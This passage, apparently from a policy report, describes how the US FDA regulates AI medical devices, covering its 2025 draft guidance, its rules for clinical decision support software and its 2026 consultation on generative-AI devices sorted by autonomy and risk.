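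In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI only where it counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025, which the firm Innolitics reproduces, lists what the agency recommends developers submit when they apply to sell such a device. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finish the guidance during the 2027 fiscal year.

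Software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. According to *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the FDA's latest guidance on this puts more weight on the information most relevant to a decision and on avoiding overload. That fits the evidence that people make poor use of long descriptions, but the guidance is again about what doctors see.

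As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no FDA-authorised device that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them once they are in use. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposal would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A device that books an ambulance would then face different requirements from one that explains a blood test, even if both ran on the same model and were wrong equally often.
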